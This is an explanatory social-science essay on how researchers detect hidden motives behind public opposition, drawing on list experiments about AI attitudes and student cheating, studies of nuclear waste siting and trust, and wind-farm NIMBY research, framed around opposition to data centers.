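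Researchers could write a similar item for data centers, such as "I would oppose a data center mainly because I want to slow down AI". If the list estimate were far above the share who say this openly, that would be good evidence of concealed motives. If the two matched, the motive could be rare, common and openly admitted, or common among people who don't recognize it in themselves. Direct answers would distinguish a rare motive from an openly admitted one, but not from an unrecognized one.

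An item without the word "because" shows even less, since a count gives every item the same weight. Someone who is furious about her electricity bill and faintly uneasy about AI adds one for each. To learn whether fear of AI drives opposition, researchers would at least have to compare the list estimates for opponents and supporters. Blair and colleagues calculated that a study of 2,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were more than 20 points. As with a regression, even a large difference wouldn't show that fear caused the opposition, because the opposition might have caused the fear.

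### What people hide about AI

Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on distrust of AI or on opposition to data centers. Existing studies that use indirect questioning mostly measure whether students use AI rather than what they think of it.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The short list had four harmless statements, such as having received a top grade or planning to take summer courses. For one group, the long list added having cheated on assignments or tests with ChatGPT. Students said that an average of 1.82 statements on the short list and 2.06 on the long list applied to them, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the short-list group directly, 9.6% admitted it.

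The gap is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33% of women in the later years of their degrees had cheated, 43 points more than women in the earlier years, which implies an impossible rate of about −10% for women in the earlier years.

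For another group, the long list added *intending* to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list and the direct question gave similar estimates, 21.6% and 22.5%. Students were more open about a plan than about past cheating, perhaps because the survey reached them through their schools' internal systems. The schools can fail students for cheating and expel them for doing it again, but they can't expel them for intending to cheat. This fits the view of Blair and colleagues that people misreport only when they have someone in mind who could learn their answer, would prefer a different one, and could punish them for the truth.

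A much larger American study also used an indirect method. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public universities in spring 2024. Kapoor reported in a 2026 interview with Chirikov that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov called the numbers conservative, partly because students had to recognize that what they did was against the rules, a problem that the privacy of an indirect method doesn't solve.

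Researchers at the University of Chicago tried a different indirect method by asking students about one another. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), about 60% of 338 students said they used AI, but the students thought that about 90% of their peers did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas, who worked on the study, said that students most often reported using AI on zero or one day a week, while their median guess for other people was four to five days. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to embarrassment. In a separate survey, students told them that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy.

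The students may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI. AI is easy to notice on other people's laptops, and The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much others drink or use drugs. A town's residents could make a similar mistake about why their neighbors oppose a data center, especially if they have read that the backlash is really about AI.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a better version of the method, in which researchers ask some people how many others *would say* they agree with a policy and ask the rest how many *truly* agree. Mistaken ideas about other people should affect both answers, so a gap between them is a better sign that people are hiding their views. For example, researchers could ask half of a town's residents how many of their neighbors would say they object to a data center because of water, and ask the other half how many truly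 object for that reason.

### Which opinions of data centers might be sensitive

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is bad for society, so general distrust of AI is unlikely to be hidden. Narrower views, such as the fear of human extinction in the example, are more likely to be.

People may be more likely to exaggerate a respectable concern than to hide an embarrassing one. In Blair and colleagues' collection, people overstated things they were expected to say by 12 points on average and understated things they were expected to hide by about four. The 12 points come partly from countries where it is dangerous to criticize the government, so the figure for an American poll would probably be lower. Still, the closest a list experiment could come to testing the water complaint itself would be to put "It would use a lot of water" on a long list. If 74% said directly that water use would bother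 them but the list implied 60%, some of the 74% would be overstating their concern.

Support may now be the opinion that draws the most social disapproval. Because so much of the public is opposed, a farmer who hopes to sell her land to a developer has good reason to keep quiet, and at most of the meetings in American Sentiment's database, nobody spoke in favor of the project. Rinken and colleagues note that other researchers have found norms working in the opposite direction from what they expected, including on immigration in Japan.

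Supporters who stay quiet at a town meeting may still answer pollsters honestly. Before the 2016 presidential election, some commentators thought Donald Trump's supporters were hiding their support from pollsters. Alexander Coppock tested this that September with a list experiment on about 5,300 Americans. When asked directly, 32.5% said they supported Trump, while the list experiment's estimate was 29.6%, so there was no sign of hidden support.

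Pollsters could look for hidden supporters of data centers without a list experiment by randomly assigning people to a phone interview or an online survey, where no interviewer can disapprove. In a Norwegian experiment of this kind described by Bursztyn and colleagues, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those surveyed online. This method adds no noise to anyone's answer, but it doesn't reassure people who fear that somebody will trace their responses later.

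A secret ballot protects voters' privacy at least as well as a list experiment protects respondents', and a vote count has no sampling error. If many people had been hiding their support for data centers, the projects should have done better in the November 3 votes than in the surveys, but the side that wanted restrictions won nearly every local measure. Those places aren't typical, since residents had often organized to put a measure on the ballot, and a few points of hidden support could have gone unnoticed in a lopsided vote. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a large group of hidden supporters.

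## Nuclear power: risk, dread and trust

Opponents of nuclear power have mostly said they fear accidents and waste. Many engineers, who had calculated that reactors kill very few people, concluded that the public didn't know the facts. Psychologists and sociologists have been testing that explanation since the 1970s.

### What people mean by "risky"

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The groups included 30 college students, 15 professional risk experts and 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization. The table shows how these groups ranked four of the items, with 1 as the riskiest.

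| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Electric power from other sources | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The League members and students judged differently, even though they expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. But their estimates for an especially disastrous year were roughly 100 times higher. They already believed that reactors seldom kill anyone, so a pamphlet showing this would have been nothing new to them.

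The researchers also had people rate each hazard on characteristics such as whether the risk is voluntary, whether people can control it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces a set of related scales to a few underlying dimensions. In a larger version of the study, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, two dimensions stood out. *Dread* combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. *Unfamiliarity*, which the researchers called "unknown risk", covered hazards that are new, invisible, slow to cause harm and poorly understood.

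People rated nuclear power near the extreme on both dread and unfamiliarity. They dreaded X-rays far less, although X-rays also involve radiation. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered much less.

These results compare average ratings of hazards, so they explain why nuclear power worries people more than bicycles do, but not why one woman opposes a reactor that her neighbor supports. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the same characteristics accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. A halo effect may also have contributed, since someone who dislikes nuclear power could rate it badly on every scale.

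Still, the studies suggest that some apparent proxy grievances are real concerns that others have misunderstood. A woman who calls a reactor dangerous may mean that it could ruin her county in a day and that she could do nothing to stop it. An engineer who takes "dangerous" to mean deaths per year will conclude that she is either wrong or hiding her real reason.

### Who would run Yucca Mountain

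In 1987, Congress made Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the only candidate site for a permanent underground repository for the country's most radioactive waste. The Department of Energy was to build and run the repository. Most technical experts thought the waste could be stored there safely, and one called its disposal a "non-risk". *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) used surveys to explain why the public disagreed so strongly.

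In a fall 1989 telephone survey of more than 2,500 people in Nevada, in Southern California and across the country, the median respondent wanted to live at least 200 miles from a nuclear waste repository, twice as far as from a chemical landfill. In Nevada, 69% said they would vote against the repository proposed for their state and 14% said they would vote for it. By March 1991, opposition had reached 80%. Nearly three-quarters of Nevadans in the 1989 survey wanted the state to keep fighting the repository even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

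Before any of these questions, the interviewers asked people what came to mind when they thought of a repository. Including an extra survey in Phoenix, 3,334 people gave 10,000 answers. More than 56% of the answers were negative, and "dangerous" was the most common. "Safe" came up 37 times. People rarely brought up distrust unprompted. The researchers put only 32 answers in a category for criticism of the decision makers or the process, but when interviewers asked about the Department of Energy directly, 68% of the national sample disagreed that it could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully.

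Distrust and fear of leaks aren't competing explanations, because the danger depends partly on who is in charge. Suppose a resident thinks a well-run repository has a 0.1% chance of contaminating her water and a badly run one has a 10% chance. Her overall estimate depends on how likely she thinks good management is:

99% likely: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

50% likely: 0.50 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 10% ≈ 5%

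If engineers halve the risk at a well-run repository, someone who doubts the managers will lower her estimate of the chance of contamination only from 5.05% to 5.025%. She can rationally remain opposed. She gives contamination as her reason, and distrust helps drive her opposition, but distrust is also part of why she expects contamination.

Nevadans also had evidence for their doubts. The department ran the plants that had made the country's nuclear weapons, and cleaning up the contamination from waste that had leaked there would cost an estimated $150 billion or more. The public had recently learned that the plant at Hanford, Washington, had released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository*, an analysis of a 1988 survey in Nevada, suggested that lack of trust in the department could explain both people's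 opposition to the repository and their perception of its risk.

The department responded by reorganizing and promising better science, which Slovic and colleagues called naive. They compared the department to a bookkeeper who embezzles once and then regains little trust from a hundred honest days.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The Nevada surveys measured distrust but couldn't show in much detail how it developed. The sociologist Brian Wynne examined this in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) through long interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England.

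After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. Government scientists said the effects would be negligible. Six weeks later, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas. The scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but it became indefinite. They had relied on studies of clay soils, which trap caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants keep taking it up, so the lambs kept eating contaminated grass. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* puts the number of sheep affected across the country at more than four million, on about 9,000 farms. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

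The most contaminated hills were close to Sellafield, a large nuclear complex, and many farmers suspected that the caesium came from there. Scientists told them that the ratio between two forms of caesium made this impossible. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, compared with about ten to one for material from Sellafield.

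When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many talked about a 1957 fire at Sellafield that had forced farmers to pour away contaminated milk. The team first thought the farmers were changing the subject, then realized they were answering the question. Officials had been secretive about the fire, and the farmers saw no reason to believe the same institutions now.

The farmers had newer reasons for distrust too. An official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no sheep would touch. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, ignored the farmers' warning that hill sheep lose condition when confined, and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. When farmers asked for measurements of caesium on the hilltops from before Chernobyl, the ministry sent figures for other places or later dates. The farmers were also partly right about the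 caesium. Scientists later said only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers' suspicion wasn't a convenient excuse, because blaming Sellafield went against their economic interests. It implied that their lambs had been contaminated for years. Many didn't voice their suspicion in public, partly because relatives and neighbors worked at the plant. Wynne thought a survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

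*Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that included the study, concluded that interviews like these showed that local people found science difficult and were generally suspicious of experts. The farmers' reasons were too specific for general suspicion to explain them fully, but Wynne had no comparison group. Interviews with restricted farmers far from any nuclear site would have helped to show how much the history of Sellafield mattered.

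### Whether distrust comes first

Distrust could also result from opposition. J. Richard Eiser and his colleagues raised this possibility in a 2002 study of attitudes to food technologies. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested it in 2005 with three British data sets on genetically modified food.

On one account, distrust makes a technology seem less safe, and this makes people oppose it. On the other, people have a general feeling about the technology, and both their trust in regulators and their view of its safety follow from that feeling. The two accounts predict different correlations (r) between trust (T), perceived safety (S) and acceptance (A):

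if trust affects acceptance only through perceived safety: r(T,A) = r(T,S) × r(S,A)

if acceptance shapes both of the others: r(T,S) = r(T,A) × r(S,A)

Suppose a survey finds correlations of 0.6 between trust and acceptance, 0.7 between perceived safety and acceptance, and 0.42 between trust and perceived safety. If acceptance shapes both trust and perceived safety, the correlation between those two should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which matches the survey. If trust instead affects acceptance only through perceived safety, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be 0.42 × 0.7, or about 0.29, less than half the observed 0.6. Poortinga and Pidgeon's results favored the first explanation, and they concluded that trust is an expression of people's acceptance rather than a cause of it.

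But the second equation would fit equally well if distrust made people dislike the technology and the dislike then made it seem unsafe. So the correlations count against the idea that distrust works by making people expect more harm, as it did for the resident in the Nevada example, but they can't show that the dislike came before the distrust.

The order of events helps a little. The fire happened 29 years before the sheep ban, but Wynne reports that the farmers showed no open hostility in 1957 and mostly stayed out of a 1977 public inquiry into expanding the site. The full extent of the secrecy came out only after 1987. The ban may have changed how the farmers saw the fire, though Wynne thinks they had privately doubted the authorities for years and the ban led them to voice those doubts. In Nevada, trust in the governor, who was fighting the repository, rose between 1989 and 1991 while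 trust in the Department of Energy fell. People who oppose a project have a reason to like an official who is fighting it, so some of the trust in the governor probably did result from opposition to the repository.

Experiments with news stories suggest that both accounts are partly right. In 1993, Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was that a board of local residents and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. In a similar 2004 study of genetically modified food by Poortinga and Pidgeon, people with firm opinions mostly interpreted the news to fit those opinions, while people in the middle gave more weight to bad news. If data centers are similar, a secret deal with a county would create the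 most distrust among undecided residents and would confirm what committed opponents already think.

Distrust can be justified even if it did not cause a person's opposition. Someone may have opposed the Nevada repository before she knew anything about Hanford, and what she later learned about it would still be a good reason to doubt the department.

### Removing the word "nuclear"

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tried to measure how much resistance to nuclear power remains when people are given figures on its risks. They asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would cut carbon emissions. Half saw the names of the energy sources, such as solar, natural gas and nuclear. The other half saw only the environmental and accident risks of each unnamed source. Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of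 Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, explain that both groups saw how many people had died in the worst accident involving each source.

The group that saw the names chose 40% less nuclear power than the group that didn't, so the second group chose about two-thirds more (100 units for every 60). Abdulla (2018) calculated that this increase would require more than 40 new plants in addition to the 99 then operating in the United States.

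Both groups had the same figures on accident deaths, so those deaths can't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to dread, but it includes the effect of everything people associate with "nuclear" that the risk figures left out. Some people may have been thinking of waste, nuclear weapons or the industry's honesty, and others of construction costs. Someone who avoids nuclear power because she expects it to be expensive isn't showing dread, and a planner who treated her objection as fear would misunderstand it. The "AI data center" label raises the same problem.

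Even if dread explains the whole gap, it may not have been what stopped companies from building reactors. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) described high costs as a bigger obstacle to the industry at the time than public fear.

### Paying people to accept waste

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village where the authorities were considering a repository for the less radioactive kinds of nuclear waste. They asked residents whether they would accept it, then asked again, supposing that parliament had decided to pay every resident. As Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports, acceptance among the 305 residents fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. In a second survey, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the payment made no difference. When the economists raised the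 offer to people who had refused it, only one person accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think many residents had agreed out of civic duty, because the waste had to go somewhere, and that the money weakened this sense of duty by making the decision a sale. Economists call this effect *crowding out*. Another possibility is that a generous offer made the repository seem more dangerous. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of people saw a connection between the size of the payment and the risk. But people may not know how an offer affected them, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't know how the teacher's manner had affected them.

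Half of the residents had accepted the repository without payment, so the offer itself seems to have created an objection. An analyst who knew only that the payment had failed might instead conclude that residents had a hidden objection no money could address. A technology company's cash offer to the neighbors of a planned data center could also create an objection.

People don't always react to money this way. In 1994, Wolfenschiessen approved the repository in a real vote, under a plan that included annual payments to the community. Voters in the wider canton narrowly rejected it a year later. Perhaps an agreement that a village negotiates feels less like a bribe than a sum for each resident does. More recently, Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that about two-thirds of people, both nationally and in the region it has proposed, would accept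 a deep repository. Nagra is responsible for building the repository and paid for the survey. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, on the same survey, reports that 71% approve of rewarding the host region as long as the reward isn't excessive.

### The reason a court will accept

American law gave opponents of nuclear power a reason to make economic arguments. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates radiation safety, while the states decide whether a power plant is needed and what it should cost. A state that banned reactors because they were dangerous would be intruding on federal authority.

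In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the state was really regulating safety. California replied that its concern was economic. Reactors store used fuel in pools, and if the pools filled up with nowhere to send the fuel, the plants might have to shut down, leaving customers with an expensive and unreliable source of power.

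In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants. According to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), the result surprised many observers. The utilities suspected that the state's economic rationale hid a concern about safety. They had some evidence, since the legislature passed the law while Californians were about to vote on Proposition 15, a stricter measure that focused on safety. But the justices declined to search for the state's true motive, reasoning that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and that a state could stop new reactors on economic grounds anyway. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have let a state ban new plants because of safety concerns, which would have made a pretext unnecessary.

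*PG&E and Silkwood*, a law journal article on the ruling, calls the state's concern "ostensibly" economic. The economic argument may have been a pretext for some legislators, but it was also sound. The U.S. Supreme Court said the waste problem had both a safety side and an economic side. The court in the Carlsbad cell tower case, by contrast, looked for the concern behind the residents' worries about property values.

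### How American opinion has changed

Gallup found that American support for using nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, one point below the 2010 record. But 53% opposed a local plant in the Gallup poll that also asked about data centers. That opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001 (Gioino, 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*).

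The United States still has no permanent repository, so the complaint about waste is as accurate as it was in 1989. Some people who changed their minds must have decided they could live with the problem, or never have cared much about it. Others may still worry about waste, but less than about energy prices or climate change. Gallup's analysts linked the low in 2016 to cheap gasoline, which made new sources of energy seem less necessary.

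Dread may also have faded as the memory of accidents did. Slovic and colleagues predicted in 1991 that people would need a very long time without damaging incidents to believe the technology was safe. The recovery fits that prediction, but it could also have happened if people still feared accidents as much as ever but wanted the electricity more.

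## Wind farms and the NIMBY explanation

Most Americans favor nuclear power, but most also oppose having a plant nearby. Researchers have studied this kind of mismatch most closely in disputes over wind farms. In the early 2000s, about 80% of the British public told pollsters they favored wind energy, yet only about a quarter of contracted wind capacity was operating. Many commentators blamed NIMBYism. They thought people liked wind farms until a developer picked a site near their homes, and that much of what objectors then told planners about birds and scenery was a pretext, because complaining about their own view or house price would sound selfish.

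### Two gaps that look like one

Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, pointed out that this explanation confuses two gaps. The *social gap* is the difference between the high support for wind energy in polls and the low success rate of projects. The *individual gap* occurs when one person favors wind energy but actively opposes a particular wind farm. NIMBYism requires the individual gap, but the social gap can arise without it. Suppose 80 of a village's 100 residents want a wind farm and 20 don't. If 15 opponents and five supporters write to the planners, three-quarters of the letters will oppose the wind farm, even though no resident holds inconsistent views.

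The social gap also proved hard to measure. Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'*, found that British planners approved more than half of the onshore applications they decided between 2004 and 2010. In the same years, developers applied to build 854 wind farms and finished 201, or 23.5%, though some of the others were still in progress. Developers can also drop a project for reasons unrelated to the neighbors, such as cost. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence of local hostility, whatever the motive for that hostility.

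### Silent supporters, conditional supporters and free riders

Bell, Gray and Haggett offered three explanations of the social gap. In the first, the *democratic deficit*, a minority who dislike wind power dominate the planning process because the majority don't take part. Opponents have a good reason to take part, since one successful objection fully protects the view they care about. A supporter who wants a cleaner climate gains almost nothing from one more wind farm. If this explanation is right, randomly surveyed residents should be much more supportive than those who write in.

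When planners consulted the public about the Carno wind farm in central Wales in 1994, 47 people objected and 40 supported it. A few months later, University of Wales researchers surveyed a random sample of people living a few miles away, near a wind farm that was already running, and found 74% in favor of it and 23% against. Bell and colleagues warned against making too much of this difference. Opposition to wind farms tends to fall once they are running, so Carno's neighbors may have been more hostile at the time of the consultation. The planners also approved the project despite the objections.

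The second explanation is *qualified support*. Pollsters usually ask whether people favor wind energy without asking about conditions, but many supporters have them. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, for example, welcomed renewable energy in principle as long as it didn't damage the beauty and tranquillity of the countryside. If this explanation is right, a member who opposes a wind farm on a famous ridge near her house will also oppose similar projects far away, and will accept a local one that meets her conditions.

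The third explanation is self-interest, which is NIMBYism in the strict sense. Suppose 100 districts could each host a wind farm. Each farm would bring every household in the country benefits worth $2 a year and cost each household in its host district $50 a year in lost scenery and quiet.

every district hosts: 100 × $2 − $50 = $150 per household

one district refuses and the other 99 host: 99 × $2 = $198 per household in the district that refused

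A district that refuses a wind farm saves $50 and loses $2, whatever the other districts do. If every district reasons this way, no wind farms get built and no district benefits. A true NIMBY wants the wind farms built but wants other people to put up with them.

Someone who opposes a wind farm because it would lower house prices isn't necessarily a NIMBY. As Bell and colleagues explained in 2013, a man who opposes any wind farm that would lower house prices, his own or anyone else's, is a qualified supporter of wind power. He would be a NIMBY only if he accepted wind farms that lowered other people's house prices but not his own.

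### How rare NIMBYs are

Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch social scientist who studied attitudes to wind power for decades, accepted that NIMBYism exists but concluded that "its significance remains very limited". When he surveyed members of a Dutch environmental group, they judged wind farms by how intrusive they would look and how they would affect the chosen site, as people who support wind power with conditions would. He found something similar in disputes over waste facilities, where he and Devilee built a scale from the selfish motives that planners attributed to opponents. Those motives did not shape people's sense of risk. Perceived injustice, the fairness of the process and commitment to other people mattered more.

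Bell and colleagues agreed in 2013 that NIMBYs are probably few, but thought the literature overstated how conclusive the evidence was. Most studies weren't designed to tell a NIMBY from a qualified supporter. Interviews with a few dozen campaigners could easily miss the NIMBYs, and a campaigner who was one would have good reason to talk about the landscape instead. Researchers could look for NIMBYs with a survey that describes the same wind farm, with the same effects on the same number of homes, and randomly places it near the respondent or near a similar town elsewhere. If there are many NIMBYs, approval should be higher for the distant site.

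### Attachment to place

That experiment would also pick up people who aren't selfish at all. The environmental psychologist Devine-Wright argued in *Rethinking NIMBYism* (2009) that much of what others call NIMBYism is *place-protective action*. People form bonds with the places where they live, sometimes without noticing, and resist changes that threaten those bonds. Bell and colleagues added the "place-protector" to their list of types in 2013. A place-protector has no general rule about where wind farms should go. She opposes a particular wind farm because of what the bay or hill there means to her, and may have no opinion about other places.

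Researchers questioned 488 residents of two seaside towns in North Wales about a large wind farm proposed offshore, and the towns reacted differently. In one town, people with strong ties to the place tended to see the turbines as industry that would fence in a beautiful bay, and they opposed the project.

Money should persuade someone like this less than it would a NIMBY. *Place attachment and preferences for land-based wind power*, a Norwegian study in which people chose between versions of a proposed wind farm, found that strongly attached residents required more compensation and were more likely to choose no wind farm every time. The next table shows how each kind of opponent would probably react to three changes.

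| Type of opponent | A similar wind farm in a similar place elsewhere | A redesign that meets the stated objection | A large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes wind power everywhere | Opposes it | Still opposes | Probably still opposes |
| Qualified supporter | Opposes it | Accepts | Probably still opposes |
| NIMBY | Accepts it | Accepts only if her own loss disappears | Accepts |
| Place-protector | Accepts it or has no view | Accepts only if the place keeps its character | Probably still opposes |

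All four could say at the same meeting that the turbines will ruin the landscape. For the qualified supporter and the place-protector, that would be their real motive. A place-protector may still raise a proxy grievance by talking about birds instead, because planners have rules about birds but none about what a bay means to her.

### The neighbors of American turbines

Much of this research covered wind farms that had already become controversial, so it is a poor guide to typical ones. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, 2019) instead used a random sample of Americans living within five miles of a large turbine, the same radius that the Pew Research Center later used for data centers. Of the 1,705 people surveyed in 2016, 57% had a positive attitude to their local wind project, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative.

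Distance by itself was almost unrelated to attitude, although people living nearest the turbines should have been the most negative if the main objection was to having turbines in their own backyards. Hoen and colleagues ran regressions on attitude, measured on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The second regression added how fair people thought the planning process had been, and the third added their general opinions, such as whether they favored wind power and thought the turbines suited the landscape.

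| | Basic facts only | Plus fairness | Plus general opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within half a mile, rather than three to five miles away | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Can see a turbine from home | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Can hear a turbine indoors with the windows closed | −1.13 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| Thinks the process was "not at all" fair | not included | −1.12 | −0.37 |
| Thinks the process was "very" fair | not included | +1.15 | +0.55 |

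Among people who heard the turbines equally, those living closest were slightly more positive than those farther away. Seeing a turbine made no measurable difference to attitudes, but hearing one did, so noise complaints near wind farms have a real basis. The gap in attitude between people who thought the process was very fair and those who thought it wasn't fair at all was more than two points out of a possible four. Adding fairness to the regression raised the share of differences in attitude it explained from 19% to 37%.

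Firestone, Hoen and colleagues (2018), in *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects*, used the same survey to study what made the process seem fair to residents who had known about the project before construction. About 48% agreed that the developer had been open and transparent, but only 13% thought they had personally had a say. The developer's openness predicted perceived fairness more strongly than the combined effect of residents having a say, the community having a say and the community being able to change the outcome. Answering questions truthfully may therefore help a developer more than holding meetings where everyone gets three minutes to speak.

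Perceived fairness has the same weakness as trust in the nuclear studies, since people who like a wind farm may remember its planning more kindly. When Firestone and colleagues asked people directly, about two-thirds said the process hadn't changed their opinion of the project or that they didn't know, 20% said it had made them more positive, and 13% said more negative. The process probably does change some minds, but fewer than the regression suggests.

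The survey also leaves out some of the angriest people. It covered only completed projects, so it missed places where opponents had blocked one. Residents who moved in after construction were more positive than those already there, presumably because people who hate turbines don't buy houses next to them. These gaps in the sample may also explain why Hoen and colleagues found that people strongly attached to their area were slightly more positive about the turbines, the reverse of the finding in the Welsh town. They also suggest that attached residents object only if they think turbines don't belong there. People differ on this, because some see a turbine as industrial and others see it as clean energy.

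### Symptoms from a silent loudspeaker

Some people near wind farms report headaches, dizziness, nausea or a racing heart, and blame *infrasound*, sound too low in pitch for people to hear. Turbines produce it, as do traffic, ocean waves and the human heartbeat. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound* (2021) reports that infrasound has caused dizziness and nausea in laboratories, but only at higher levels than turbines produce.

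Health complaints about wind farms might be a pretext for people who dislike the view, or people might develop symptoms because they expect them. Crichton, Dodd and colleagues (2014), in *Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?*, tested the second explanation on 54 students at the University of Auckland. Half watched television clips of people describing symptoms they had suffered near wind farms, and half watched experts explain that infrasound from wind farms wouldn't cause symptoms. Each student then spent two ten-minute sessions in a listening room. The students thought they were hearing infrasound in both sessions, but the loudspeaker played it in only one, and the experimenter didn't know which.

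Before and during each session, the students rated 24 symptoms. These are the average numbers they reported:

| | Before infrasound | During infrasound | Before silence | During silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched people describing symptoms | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Watched experts | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The students who had watched people describing symptoms reported about two more symptoms during each session than before it, whether or not the loudspeaker was playing anything. The extra symptoms were mostly those commonly blamed on infrasound. The other group reported no increase. Both groups had averaged more than six symptoms before the sessions, such as tiredness or stiff muscles, so they had plenty of ordinary sensations to reinterpret. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines*, which defends this explanation, describes people checking their bodies for symptoms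 they have been told to expect. Doctors call harm from negative expectations the *nocebo effect*.

The experiment can't show whether the students felt worse or were just readier to report what they felt, and they spent only ten minutes in a laboratory, while neighbors live beside wind farms for years. Evidence from people who live near turbines supports its findings, though. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* (2025) describes a survey in which 5% of residents, and 15% of those within about a mile and a half of a turbine, had symptoms they attributed to infrasound. In tests, these people were no more sensitive to infrasound than their neighbors, and infrasound didn't change their heart rates or how annoyed they felt.

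Some of the residents' complaints were accurate. *Health position paper and redox perspectives* (2023) reports that audible turbine noise increases annoyance and that residents closer to turbines report more disturbed sleep. A woman who sleeps badly because of the noise and blames infrasound for her headaches is sincere about both complaints, though the second is probably mistaken.

Her mistaken complaint could be a driver of her opposition or a rationalization of it, depending on whether she heard about infrasound before or after she came to dislike the turbines. The Auckland experiment randomly assigned students to the clips they watched, so it shows that the information can come first and produce the symptoms.

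Testing whether a remedy ends the complaint would be misleading in her case. Suppose the county moves the turbines farther away and she still expects infrasound to reach her. Crichton and colleagues think complaints might continue because the expectation hasn't changed. An analyst might then call her health complaint a proxy because it continued after the remedy, when the remedy had dealt with the wrong cause.

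### Organized opponents and false claims

In *Prevalence and Predictors of Wind Energy Opposition in North America* (2023), the political scientist Leah Stokes and her colleagues studied wind projects in the United States and Canada from 2000 to 2016. About 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones faced significant opposition, which became more common over time. Protests were usually small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. Opposition was more likely in areas with a larger share of white residents in the United States and in wealthier areas in Canada.

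These patterns could mean that wealthier or whiter communities dislike wind farms more, or that they find it easier to hire lawyers and get officials to listen. Bell and colleagues reported a similar pattern in England, where developers were more likely to lose appeals in places with higher life expectancy, higher voter turnout and more second homes. The number of fights in a place is therefore a poor measure of how many people there object.

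Small groups have still changed the rules in many places. In its 2025 report, Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law counted 459 counties and municipalities with severe restrictions on renewable energy, up from 395 a year earlier.

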